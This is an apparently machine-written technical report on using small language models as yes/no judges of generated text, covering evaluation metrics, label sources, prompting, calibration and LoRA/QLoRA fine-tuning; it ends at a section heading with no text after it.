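# Small language models as yes/no judges of generated text: prompting, fine-tuning and testing on unseen sources

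## What a binary judge does and how its verdicts are scored

Companies and researchers who build on language models need to know how often the output is wrong, unsupported or unsafe, but the models write far more than people can read. Many therefore use a second language model, called a judge, to check the output. The judge receives the text and instructions, sometimes with a reference answer or the document the text should be based on, and returns a verdict. A binary judge returns one of two verdicts, such as correct or incorrect.

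Large commercial models do much of this work through a paid online interface. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a benchmark of long expert-level writing tasks, lists three concerns about this: costs grow quickly, confidential text goes to someone else's server, and the provider can change the model without notice, which makes old and new scores incomparable. Running a small model on the user's own machine eases all three. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) make the same case in *SLMJury*, where "small" means up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

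How much the cost of a judge matters depends on volume. Laddha and colleagues write the cost of a commercial judge as $C = N(\alpha B_{in} + \beta B)$, where $N$ is the number of texts, $B_{in}$ is the length of the prompt, $B$ is the length allowed for the output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the prices per input and output token (a word or piece of a word). With a one-word verdict, nearly all the cost comes from the prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices of 5 dollars per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20 cents for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. If each prompt has 1,000 tokens, 600 verdicts cost about 3 dollars with Opus and 12 cents with Qwen, a difference too small to decide which judge to use. A million verdicts cost about 5,000 dollars with Opus and 200 dollars with Qwen.

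Privacy can be reason enough to use a local judge, however many texts need judging. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a judge for the psychological safety of chatbot conversations that runs on a single Mac with 48 GB of memory, so the transcripts never leave the machine. Running the same frozen model with the same random seed reproduces the score. The model has 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for each token, so the term "small" is used loosely in this field.

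### Yes/no verdicts, pairwise choices and graded scores

A yes/no judge assesses one output at a time. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls this pointwise evaluation, as opposed to pairwise evaluation, where the judge picks the better of two outputs. Pairwise tests produce balanced labels, so plain accuracy is a suitable measure, but in pointwise tests one label is often rare. Pairwise judges also tend to favor whichever output is in a particular position. When Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on pairs, Qwen 3 8B's choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions, although its verdicts hardly changed between runs. A frozen local model is repeatable in this way, which is useful but doesn't show that its verdicts are right.

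Other judges give a score, say from 1 to 5. A cut-off turns a score into a yes/no verdict, but a model that is good at scoring may not be good at yes/no verdicts, and vice versa. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small judges. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 gave the most accurate correct/incorrect verdicts but ranked ninth at scoring conversations, measured against the scores of two much larger models. Many good studies of judges use pairs or scores, so their results only partly apply to yes/no verdicts.

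### Sources, generators and a worked example

The word "source" can mean the passage behind a summary, the model that wrote the summary, or the dataset. In this report, a source is the item from which outputs were generated, such as one passage or one question. A generator is the model that wrote the output, and a corpus is a dataset of many sources collected in the same way.

Suppose a team takes 100 news passages (the sources) from one corpus, and six language models (the generators) each write one summary of every passage. People then label each of the 600 summaries "faithful" if the passage supports everything in it and "unfaithful" otherwise. They label 150 summaries, or 25%, unfaithful. Because a confusing passage can cause errors in all six of its summaries, the 600 labels carry less information than 600 unrelated ones would. For a similar reason, a fair test keeps all six summaries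 of a passage together, in either the training data or the test data.

In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 questions about human rights to four chatbots and collected 4,496 responses. Two annotators divided the responses between them and judged each one against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They found 1,116 (24.8%) misaligned, so aligned responses outnumbered misaligned ones by about three to one.

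### Scoring the verdicts

A confusion matrix counts the items with each combination of the judge's verdict and the label. The table gives invented counts for Judge A's verdicts on the 600 summaries.

| | Label: unfaithful | Label: faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: unfaithful | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Judge A: faithful | 60 | 420 | 480 |
| Total | 150 | 450 | 600 |

The positive class is "unfaithful", since the judge's task is to detect unfaithful summaries. Its verdicts include 90 true positives (TP), 30 false positives (FP), 60 false negatives (FN) and 420 true negatives (TN). Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels, here 510 of 600, or 85%. Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful summaries that the judge flags, here 90 of 150, or 60%. Specificity is the share of faithful summaries that it passes, here 420 of 450, or 93%.

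F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are right (here 90 of 120):

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN} = \frac{180}{270} = 0.67$$

The F1 formula omits true negatives, so the result depends on which class counts as positive. With "faithful" as the positive class, the same table gives an F1 of 0.90. Any report of F1 therefore needs to name the positive class.

The Matthews correlation uses all four cells and gives the same value whichever class is positive. It is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, the verdicts and the labels:

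$$MCC = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} = 0.58$$

Cohen's kappa starts from the observed agreement $p_o$ and subtracts the agreement $p_e$ that two unconnected raters would reach if each used the labels as often as these two do. Judge A flags 20% of the summaries and the labels mark 25%, so $p_e = 0.20 \times 0.25 + 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.65$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} = 0.57$$

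A program that always outputs "faithful" matches 450 of the 600 labels, an accuracy of 75%. Its chance agreement is also 0.75, so its kappa is 0. Judge A's accuracy of 85% is ten points above this baseline. The next table adds Judge B, which flags more summaries as unfaithful than Judge A does. It catches 120 of the 150 unfaithful summaries but also flags 90 faithful ones.

| Measure | Always "faithful" | Judge A | Judge B |
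|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 93% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 77% | 80% |
| F1 for "unfaithful" | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 (by convention) | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Accuracy, Matthews correlation and kappa favour Judge A, F1 gives a tie, and balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) favours Judge B. Collot and colleagues argue for balanced accuracy when the purpose is to compare generators. If a generator's true rate of unfaithful summaries is $x$, a judge will measure $y = \text{sensitivity} \cdot x + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - x)$. The measured difference between two generators is therefore the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is called Youden's J. A true difference of 10 points is measured as 5.3 points with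 Judge A and 6 points with Judge B. Both judges also misstate the overall rate, at 20% and 35% instead of 25%, but a user can correct this if the judge's error rates are known. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing the judge by balanced accuracy found the one that best ranked the generators 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. However, the simulated judges had random error rates, and many were far worse than any that a team would consider using.

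Judge B misses 30 fewer unfaithful summaries than Judge A but raises 60 more false alarms, so it is better for filtering out bad summaries only when a miss does more than twice as much harm as a false alarm.

The base rate, the share of items that are truly unfaithful, also affects some of these scores, even when the judge stays the same. If only 5% of the summaries were unfaithful and Judge A kept its sensitivity and specificity, its accuracy would rise to 92% and its kappa would fall to 0.38. Collot and colleagues object to kappa partly because it depends on the base rate. They also argue that kappa measures consistency between two raters, whereas a judge should be measured against the truth. That argument holds when the labels are correct, which depends on who or what produced them.

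### Where the labels come from

Most labels come from people, as in the 600-summary example, but collecting them is slow and expensive. Having a stronger model write the labels is cheaper. *ExpertLongBench* treats GPT-4o's scores as the ground truth when it tests open models as judges, and *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT as the annotator of HaluEval, a large collection of texts with and without invented content. Scoring a judge against such labels measures how closely it matches the model that wrote them, including that model's mistakes.

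A program can do the labelling when an answer can be computed. Laddha and colleagues extracted the final answer from each worked solution and compared it with the answer key by number, symbolic equivalence or multiple-choice letter. Such labels are consistent and nearly free, but they cover only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct. The judges in that study also received the reference answer, so their task was closer to comparing two answers than to judging whether one was correct.

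In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied how training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. To limit costs, they used a local model, Qwen3-Next-80B, as the judge without fine-tuning it, though at 80 billion parameters it is not small. The judge gave each response an alignment score, and they counted responses scoring below 30 as misaligned. They checked this judge against both a stronger model and a person.

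| | Against GPT-4o | Against a human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 678 | 200 |
| Both: misaligned | 144 | 60 |
| Only the judge: misaligned | 8 | 20 |
| Only the reference: misaligned | 7 | 4 |
| Neither: misaligned | 519 | 116 |
| Agreement | 97.8% | 88% |
| Agreement if the judge never flagged | 77.7% | 68% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.94 | 0.74 |

The human rater was one of the two authors and rated the responses without seeing the judge's labels. In 20 of the 24 disagreements, the judge flagged a response that the rater passed, so the rater rejected a quarter of the judge's flags. GPT-4o rejected only 8 of 152. The difference may come partly from the material, since the 678 responses came from a GPT-4.1 model, while the 200 came from versions of Qwen2.5-32B and included extra flagged cases. Even so, agreement with GPT-4o would have been a poor guide to agreement with a person here, perhaps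 because two language models tend to make the same mistakes.

### When people disagree

Human labels are also imperfect. Raad and colleagues had their two annotators cross-check 270 responses using the labels aligned, partially aligned and misaligned, and the annotators agreed on 81.9%. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, but some comes from the question itself. Ding and colleagues give the example of a news article that reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket, and a summary that says he won the Masters Tournament. A reader who knows golf would consider the claim supported, while others would think it was invented. Like this one, about 9% of the generated sentences in Ding and colleagues' benchmark were true but supported only with outside knowledge.

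People may also apply a softer rule than the written one. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open models judge every sentence separately, then combined the sentence verdicts by the strict rule and by a simple average. On AggreFact-Other, a set of 644 summaries, the average matched the human labels better for all five models. The correlations were low, at most 0.24, but a manual check also suggests that people tolerate some unsupported sentences. Of 28 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, 22 really were unsupported. HaluEval gave a similar pattern, but this is weak evidence about people if ChatGPT wrote its labels. In the 600-summary example, a judge that correctly flagged an unsupported sentence in a summary labelled faithful would be scored as giving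 a false positive.

Forcing every case into two labels hides the borderline ones. Raad and colleagues left 711 partially aligned responses out of their accuracy test, which made the test easier, and then asked the judges for a yes/no verdict on them. With identical instructions, GPT-4o-mini called 62% of them misaligned, while Fanar, a Qatari model, called 91% aligned. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that such cases can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. Choosing by the usual agreement measures gave a judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen after allowing for raters who find both answers reasonable. They propose letting raters mark both answers or adding a "maybe" option.

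A judge's agreement with human labels therefore needs to be compared with how well humans agree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for graded scores on three kinds of software text, holding out each rater in turn and comparing that person with the median of the others. The best judges from the original studies fell below the held-out human overall, and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) reported better results for judges on an easier kind of task, checking answers against a reference answer on a three-step scale. People agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.80, and 27 of 54 judges did about as well or slightly better. Neither study used yes/no verdicts, but these need the same comparison. Judge A's 85% would be poor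 if two people agreed on 95% of the 600 summaries, but respectable if they agreed on 82%.

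## Three ways to adapt a small model: instructions, examples and quantised fine-tuning

A team can turn a general instruction-tuned model into a judge in three ways. In zero-shot judging, the model gets only written instructions. In few-shot judging, the prompt also contains a few labelled examples. In fine-tuning, the team trains the model on labelled examples, which changes its behaviour permanently. This usually means adding a small set of new weights to a compressed copy of the model. The team can use all three methods to judge the 600 news summaries, 150 of which are unfaithful.

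### Zero-shot judging: instructions alone

A short judge prompt for the summaries might read:

> Below are a news passage and a summary of it. Decide whether the passage supports every claim in the summary. Use only the passage, even if you know from elsewhere that a claim is true. Answer "yes" if the passage supports every claim and "no" if it fails to support even one. Answer with one word.
>
> Passage: *(text of the passage)*
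>
> Summary: *(text of the summary)*
>
> Answer:

Under these instructions, the model must ignore outside knowledge and answer "no" if even one claim is unsupported. The instructions need to match the rule the human labellers followed, which may be more lenient.

The model uses the prompt to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program can get the verdict by letting the model write an answer and searching it for "yes" or "no", or by reading the probabilities of those two words.

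Searching the text, or parsing, works with any model. Laddha and colleagues applied six search rules in a fixed order to each answer. When they limited answers to 10 tokens, 11 of 13 small judges gave a readable verdict at least 99.9% of the time, while Qwen3-0.6B managed 98% and Llama-3.2-1B 94%. They left three reasoning models out of this test because those models would have spent all 10 tokens on reasoning. A program also needs a rule for unreadable answers. Laddha and colleagues counted them as wrong, but a team using the judge could send them to a person. The search rules need care too, since a search for the word "no" would misread "no unsupported claims".

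Reading the probabilities gives a score as well as a verdict. Suppose the model gives "yes" and its variants (such as "Yes") a combined probability of 0.60, "no" and its variants 0.15, and all other tokens 0.25. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, ignore the other tokens and rescale:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{p_y}{p_y + p_n} = \frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.15} = 0.80$$

Here $p_y$ and $p_n$ are the combined probabilities of the "yes" variants and the "no" variants. The log-odds express the same information on a scale where zero means that the two answers are equally likely:

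$$s = \ln \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \ln \frac{0.80}{0.20} = 1.39$$

Summaries with a P(yes) of 0.55 and 0.99 both parse as "yes", but a person with limited time can use the scores to check the less certain one first. A local model gives access to the probability of every token, whereas a commercial interface may show only the 20 most likely tokens.

The score means little if the model was not about to give a verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked five small judges to choose between two responses and reply with exactly one character. On a set of mostly technical questions, three Qwen3 models would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with under 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. For 924 such pairs, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two verdict tokens anyway. When they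 swapped the order of the responses, the model's choice changed on 90% of pairs, almost always because it picked whichever response came first. The figure was 47% when the model could write out its answer.

Overall accuracy differed by less than one point between the two ways of reading in seven of ten test conditions, so forced reading mainly distorted measurements of the judge's bias. A yes/no task has no first position to prefer, so forced reading would more likely produce an apparent preference for one of the two words, though Villuri and colleagues did not test this. Qwen3-8B began with a verdict on 51% of pairs when the labels were X and Y, and on 68% when they were 1 and 2.

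A team needs no labels to check how often a model's most likely next token is a verdict, and can let the model write an answer only where it isn't. This cut generation by 85% in Villuri and colleagues' tests. The token is an imperfect substitute for a written answer, because some judges began with one verdict and switched to the other while reasoning, on up to 5.5% of the pairs checked.

If the prompt asks for reasoning before the verdict, the verdict's probability is no longer a useful measure of doubt, because the reasoning has already determined the answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 279 responses from a judge that wrote its reasoning first and then chose one of four verdicts. The chosen verdict's probability had a median of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998.

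### Thresholds and the tendency towards one answer

A judge that compares "yes" with "no" passes a summary when $s$ is above a threshold $t$. The default is $t = 0$, which passes any summary with P(yes) above 0.5. If P(yes) were the true chance that a summary is faithful, the best threshold would depend only on the harm from each kind of error. Suppose a miss does $c$ times as much harm as a false alarm. Passing the summary then has an expected harm of $c(1 - P)$ and flagging it an expected harm of $P$, so passing is better when

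$$P(\text{yes}) > \frac{c}{1+c}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s > \ln c$$

If a miss does twice as much harm as a false alarm, the judge should pass only summaries with P(yes) above 0.67 (log-odds above 0.69).

An untuned model's probabilities are often skewed towards one answer whatever the text, partly because some words are more common than others in the training data. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 assigned the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two were equally common in the test data.

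The wording of the question also affects the answers. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), changing a neutral classification prompt to a yes/no wording gave Llama-3.1-8B 92% more true negatives but also 12% more false negatives, meaning that it answered "no" more often whether or not that was right. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no", so the direction of the bias depends on the model. A quick check is to run the judge on unlabelled summaries and see whether the share of "no" answers is plausible.

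If the bias shifts every score by a similar amount, moving the threshold corrects it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, GPT-3 classified too many texts as positive at the usual threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. A team with some labelled summaries can try every threshold and keep the one with the best balanced accuracy or the least total harm, as long as it tests the judge on other passages.

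A judge can also decline to answer in doubtful cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a binary judge that gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. The method uses human labels to set the threshold so that the error rate among the judge's verdicts stays below a chosen level. This guarantee assumes that the labelled items are independent draws from the material to be judged. Six summaries of the same passage do not meet that assumption.

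When people can recheck a fixed number of outputs, only the ranking matters, and the team needs no threshold at all. Let $\pi_0$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $b$ the share that people recheck, and $R$ the share of all wrong outputs that fall among those rechecked. Gulati and Wunder show that the error rate among the remaining outputs is

$$\pi_0 \, \frac{1 - R}{1 - b}$$

Suppose people recheck the 60 summaries with the lowest scores and find 45 unfaithful ones. Then $R$ is 45/150, or 0.30, and the formula gives an unfaithful share of 19.4% for the other 540, down from 25% for all 600.

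### Few-shot judging: labelled examples in the prompt

In few-shot judging, the prompt has labelled examples between the instructions and the summary to be judged. Each example contains a passage, a summary and the correct answer, in the same format as the real case. The examples show the model how to apply the instructions, for instance to a claim that is true but missing from the passage.

Random selection works poorly with so few examples. If 25% of summaries are unfaithful, eight random examples have a 10% chance of including no unfaithful summary. A sensible choice would be four faithful and four unfaithful summaries, each from a different passage, with several types of error and a few borderline cases. These passages can't then appear in the test data.

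Examples for this task are long because each includes its passage. If each example takes 800 tokens, eight lengthen a 1,000-token prompt to 7,400 tokens. At the Qwen 3 8B price given earlier, a million verdicts would then cost about 1,480 dollars instead of 200. A team running the model on its own machine can avoid most of the extra computation by processing the instructions and examples once and reusing the stored result for every summary, though storing it takes up memory.

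The choice and order of examples can also distort the verdicts. Zhao and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four examples of positive and negative film reviews. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54%, close to chance, to 93%. They identified two biases behind this, besides the preference for common words:

- **Majority label:** the model tends to repeat the label that is most frequent among the examples. On a task with 14 topics, going from no examples to one lowered accuracy from 36% to 26%, because the model often repeated the label of the single example.
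- **Latest example:** the model tends to repeat the label nearest the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and one negative, it called nearly 90% of reviews negative.

An even split of labels isn't enough, since two positive examples followed by two negative ones still produced too many negative verdicts. Mixing the order of the labels may help. A team can also run the judge with several orders and average the log-odds, which takes several times the compute. Zhao and colleagues tested models from 2019 and 2020, and current instruction-tuned models may be more stable. A team can check this by reordering the examples and counting how many verdicts change.

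Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to measure the bias with an input that has no content. They keep the instructions and examples but replace the real text with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each answer a probability of 0.5, so any difference comes from the prompt or the model. They then divide each answer's probability by its value on the empty input. With two answers, this amounts to subtracting the log-odds of the empty input:

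$$s' = s - s_{\text{N/A}}$$

In one example, the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.618 when the input was "N/A", which is equivalent to log-odds of 0.48. Contextual calibration corrects for this by moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.618. It needs no extra labels and raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points.

This correction is less suitable for checking summaries. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that on tasks with two texts, such as a question and a sentence that may answer it, putting "N/A" in both places biases the model towards saying that they match. A passage and a summary that both read "N/A" would probably have the same effect, making the judge look more inclined to say "yes" than it is. The correction would then make it flag too many summaries. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) proposes replacing "N/A" with random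 words from the unlabelled texts and averaging over many draws, but *Batch Calibration* found that this also failed on the question-and-sentence task.

*Batch Calibration* estimates bias from the average prediction over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs. This avoids artificial text but works less well when one label is rare. If 75% of summaries are faithful, a judge with accurate probabilities will have an average P(yes) of 0.75. Treating that average as bias would raise the threshold to 0.75 and cause faithful summaries to be flagged needlessly. A team with labels can avoid both problems by using them to set the threshold.

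### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Calibration shifts the scores but leaves their order unchanged, so it can't help a judge that gives faithful and unfaithful summaries the same scores. Training can change the order. In full fine-tuning, every weight in the model changes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes far fewer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and add the product of two small matrices:

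$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

A typical matrix in an 8-billion-parameter model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 values. With a rank $r$ of 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096. Together they have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 values, 0.78% as many as the original. Their product is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but each of its columns is a weighted sum of the 16 columns of $B$, which limits the changes that training can make.

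$B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so their product is initially zero and training begins from the zero-shot judge. The constant $\alpha$ scales the change, and dividing by $r$ reduces the need to adjust other settings when the rank changes. Rank-16 LoRA on every linear layer of Llama-3.1-8B trains about 42 million values, or 0.5% of the model.

After training, the team can add $BA$ to the original weights, and the judge runs as fast as the original model. It can also keep the small matrices, called an adapter, in a separate file. One copy of the base model can then serve as a faithfulness judge with one adapter and a safety judge with another. Hu and colleagues calculated that one copy of GPT-3 with 100 adapters would take 354 GB, compared with 35,000 GB for 100 full copies.

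LoRA loses little accuracy compared with full fine-tuning, although neither of the two studies cited here involved training judges. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that the two methods performed equally well on small and medium-sized datasets when LoRA was applied to all layers. LoRA performed worse when applied only to the attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had done. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning was at least as good in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

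### Storing the base model in 4 bits

LoRA still needs the whole frozen model in memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduces the memory needed by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

The most important is a number format called 4-bit NormalFloat. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Since the weights in a trained network follow a bell curve centred on zero, the format places its 16 values close together near zero and further apart towards −1 and 1. The program divides the weights into blocks of 64, scales each block by its largest absolute value and rounds every weight to the nearest of the 16 values. If the largest weight in a block is 0.08, for example, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.25 after scaling. The nearest value is 0.246, which converts back to 0.0197.

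Each block of 64 weights also needs a 32-bit scaling number, which adds 0.5 bits per weight. Double quantisation compresses the scaling numbers too, reducing this to 0.127 bits per weight. The third technique, paged optimisers, moves some of the data structures used in training to the computer's ordinary memory when a long text would otherwise exceed the graphics card's memory.

During training, the program converts the quantised weights back to 16 bits for each multiplication, so the method saves memory but not computation. Training changes only the adapter, which stays in 16 bits. The following table estimates the memory for an 8-billion-parameter model with a rank-16 adapter. It assumes 2 bytes per trained weight, 2 bytes for its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and 8 bytes for the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps.

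| Memory in GB | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 0 | 16 | 4.1 |
| Trained weights | 16 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradients | 16 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Optimiser averages | 64 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 96 | 16.5 | 4.6 |

The 12 bytes per weight for full fine-tuning match Dettmers and colleagues' figure of 780 GB for a model with 65 billion parameters. Some training programs keep an extra 4-byte copy of each weight, which would raise the total for the smaller model to 128 GB. QLoRA also uses more memory in practice than the table shows. A 4-bit model with 7 billion parameters took up 5 GB in Dettmers and colleagues' measurements, probably because some parts stay in higher precision.

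Training also needs memory for intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text, and news passages are long enough for this to matter. In Dettmers and colleagues' measurements, recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them reduced the memory for one kind of result from 567 MB to 18 MB per text, but this requires extra computation. With QLoRA, an 8-billion-parameter judge can be trained on an ordinary gaming graphics card, while full fine-tuning needs several data-centre cards.

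Rounding the weights did little harm to accuracy in Dettmers and colleagues' tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with QLoRA averaged 53.1%, compared with 53.0% for 16-bit LoRA and 52.2% for a simpler 4-bit format. These are averages over exam questions, so a team that trains a judge in 4 bits should also test it in 4 bits.

### What the model learns to output

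A training example for the summary judge consists of the prompt and the correct verdict. By default, language-model training penalises errors on every token. With a 1,000-token prompt and a one-word verdict, nearly all of the training signal would then go into predicting news articles. The usual solution is to compute the loss on the verdict alone:

$$L = -\ln P(\text{correct verdict} \mid \text{prompt})$$

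For an unfaithful summary, the loss is 1.61 if the judge gives "no" a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if it gives "no" a probability of 0.9. Dettmers and colleagues found that, on general instruction data, training on the response alone gave an average of 38.6% on MMLU, against 37.5% for training on the instruction as well. The difference could be larger for a judge, because its response is much shorter relative to its prompt.

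The model can use a classification head instead of generating a word. The head is a small new layer that turns the model's internal state after the last token into two scores, one for each verdict. It always returns a valid verdict and a score, so there is no text to parse. But it starts from random weights, so it can't use what the model has already learned about the words "yes" and "no". It also can't generate an explanation of its verdict.

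Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared generating the verdict with using a classification head on a 400-million-parameter model. The model classified user prompts, not text from other models, as safe or unsafe. With 29,095 training examples, generating the verdict scored 0.7 points higher than the head under LoRA and 0.6 points higher under full fine-tuning, but both differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The result might be different with a few hundred labels. Alderete and colleagues cite work by Schick and Schütze in which predicting a label word beat a head when examples were scarce.

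Gulati and Wunder tested a method that is similar to the head but takes less compute. They left the judge unchanged and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal activations. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters judged their own answers to maths problems. When people could review only 5% of the answers, the probe found 1 to 23 percentage points more of the errors than P(yes) did. The probe needs labels and access to the model's internals. It also ranked answers less well when trained on one set of problems and used on another.

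Alderete and colleagues added a one-sentence reason after the verdict in their training examples. The model generates the verdict first, so the reason can't influence it at test time, and the program can stop after one word. Training on these reasons still raised LoRA's balanced accuracy by 4.0 points. Adding the same fixed sentence to every example didn't help, while reasons from other prompts with the same label gave 60% of the original gain, so the content of the reasons accounts for at least part of the improvement. Some of it may also come from a poor learning rate in the comparison model, which gained 1.7 points when the researchers halved the rate.

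Other developers place the reason before the verdict. Rai (2026) did this in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, which trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to find malicious instructions hidden in documents. The verdict can then build on the reasoning, but each verdict takes longer and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are no longer useful as a score. Both studies used larger models to write the reasons, so the judge could learn any errors in them.

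### Settings and overfitting with a few hundred labels

Dettmers and colleagues used a rank of 64, an $\alpha$ of 16 and a learning rate (the size of each update) of 0.0002 for models with 7 billion parameters. Alderete and colleagues used a rank of 16 and started from the same learning rate, while Rai used a rank of 8 with an $\alpha$ of 16. Dettmers and colleagues found that the rank made no difference when LoRA covered every layer.

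The learning rate matters more. Alderete and colleagues tried six rates with LoRA on a second model of the same size. Validation accuracy was about 86% to 87% at the lower rates, 84% at 0.0002 and 68% at 0.001. The best rate for LoRA was ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. This matches Thinking Machines' result, but *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a median ratio of about 33. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared LoRA with several proposed improvements and found that all performed similarly at suitable learning rates. Trying three or four learning rates is therefore likely to be more useful than trying different versions of LoRA.

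None of these studies fine-tuned on only a few hundred labels. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, with 160 unique training examples. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the scores GPT-5.4 would give the smaller model's answers. Even before training, the model predicted these scores well above chance with a few examples in the prompt, so the training may mainly have brought out an existing ability. But they combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and GPT-5.4 gave five scores to each of many answers, which provided far more information than 160 yes/no labels would.

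Suppose the team trains on 80 of its 100 passages, which gives 480 labelled summaries, and keeps 20 passages for validation. With 16 summaries per update, one pass through the data takes 30 updates. The adapter has 42 million values to fit 480 yes/no labels, so it can easily memorise them. This is overfitting: the judge improves on the training summaries without improving on new ones. Several signs suggest it:

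- The training loss approaches zero while the validation loss rises.
- The judge becomes very confident in wrong verdicts, even if its validation accuracy stays the same.
- Repeating the training with a different random seed changes many verdicts.

Stopping earlier, lowering the learning rate and collecting labels from more passages can all help, but small differences in validation accuracy are weak evidence that a change worked. With 120 validation summaries and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error would be 3.3 percentage points if the summaries were independent, and it is probably larger because they come from only 20 passages. Alderete and colleagues also cite earlier work in which changing only the random seed produced standard deviations of 6 to 10 points in results on small tasks.

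The balance of labels in the training data also affects the verdicts. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on product reviews, about 20% of them negative. In a second version, they raised this share to 50%. Accuracy on film reviews was 77% with the original data and 58% with the balanced data, because the second model called too many reviews negative. The balanced data gave the better result on a test of toxic text, 50% against 39%.

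A team may still want to train on equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful summaries, so that the training data includes enough errors, and then correct the judge's scores for the true proportions. If 75% of summaries are faithful in use, the correction adds $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$ to the log-odds of "yes". This assumes that the training summaries differ from those in use only in the proportion that are faithful.

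### What each method needs

All three methods need labelled outputs for testing, and the table lists what they need beyond that.

| | Labels | Computing | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None, or some to set a threshold | A short prompt for each verdict | Check the wording and threshold again when the model changes |
| Few-shot | A handful for the prompt, and some to set a threshold | A longer prompt for each verdict, or memory to store the processed examples | As for zero-shot; replace examples when the labelling rule or the material changes |
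| Fine-tuning with LoRA or QLoRA | Usually hundreds or thousands for training, and some for validation | A graphics card for training, then a short prompt for each verdict | Retrain when the base model or the labelling rule changes; keep the adapter, base model and prompt format together |

Whichever method a team uses, it may need to update the judge when the material changes, for instance when it starts using different generators and the summaries contain different kinds of errors. The team can edit instructions or examples and test the new prompt the same day, but it may have to collect new labels before fine-tuning again. An adapter also works only with the base model it was trained on, so the team needs to keep its labelled data to train a new adapter when it moves to a newer model.

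## Why test folds should be split by source, and how to do it

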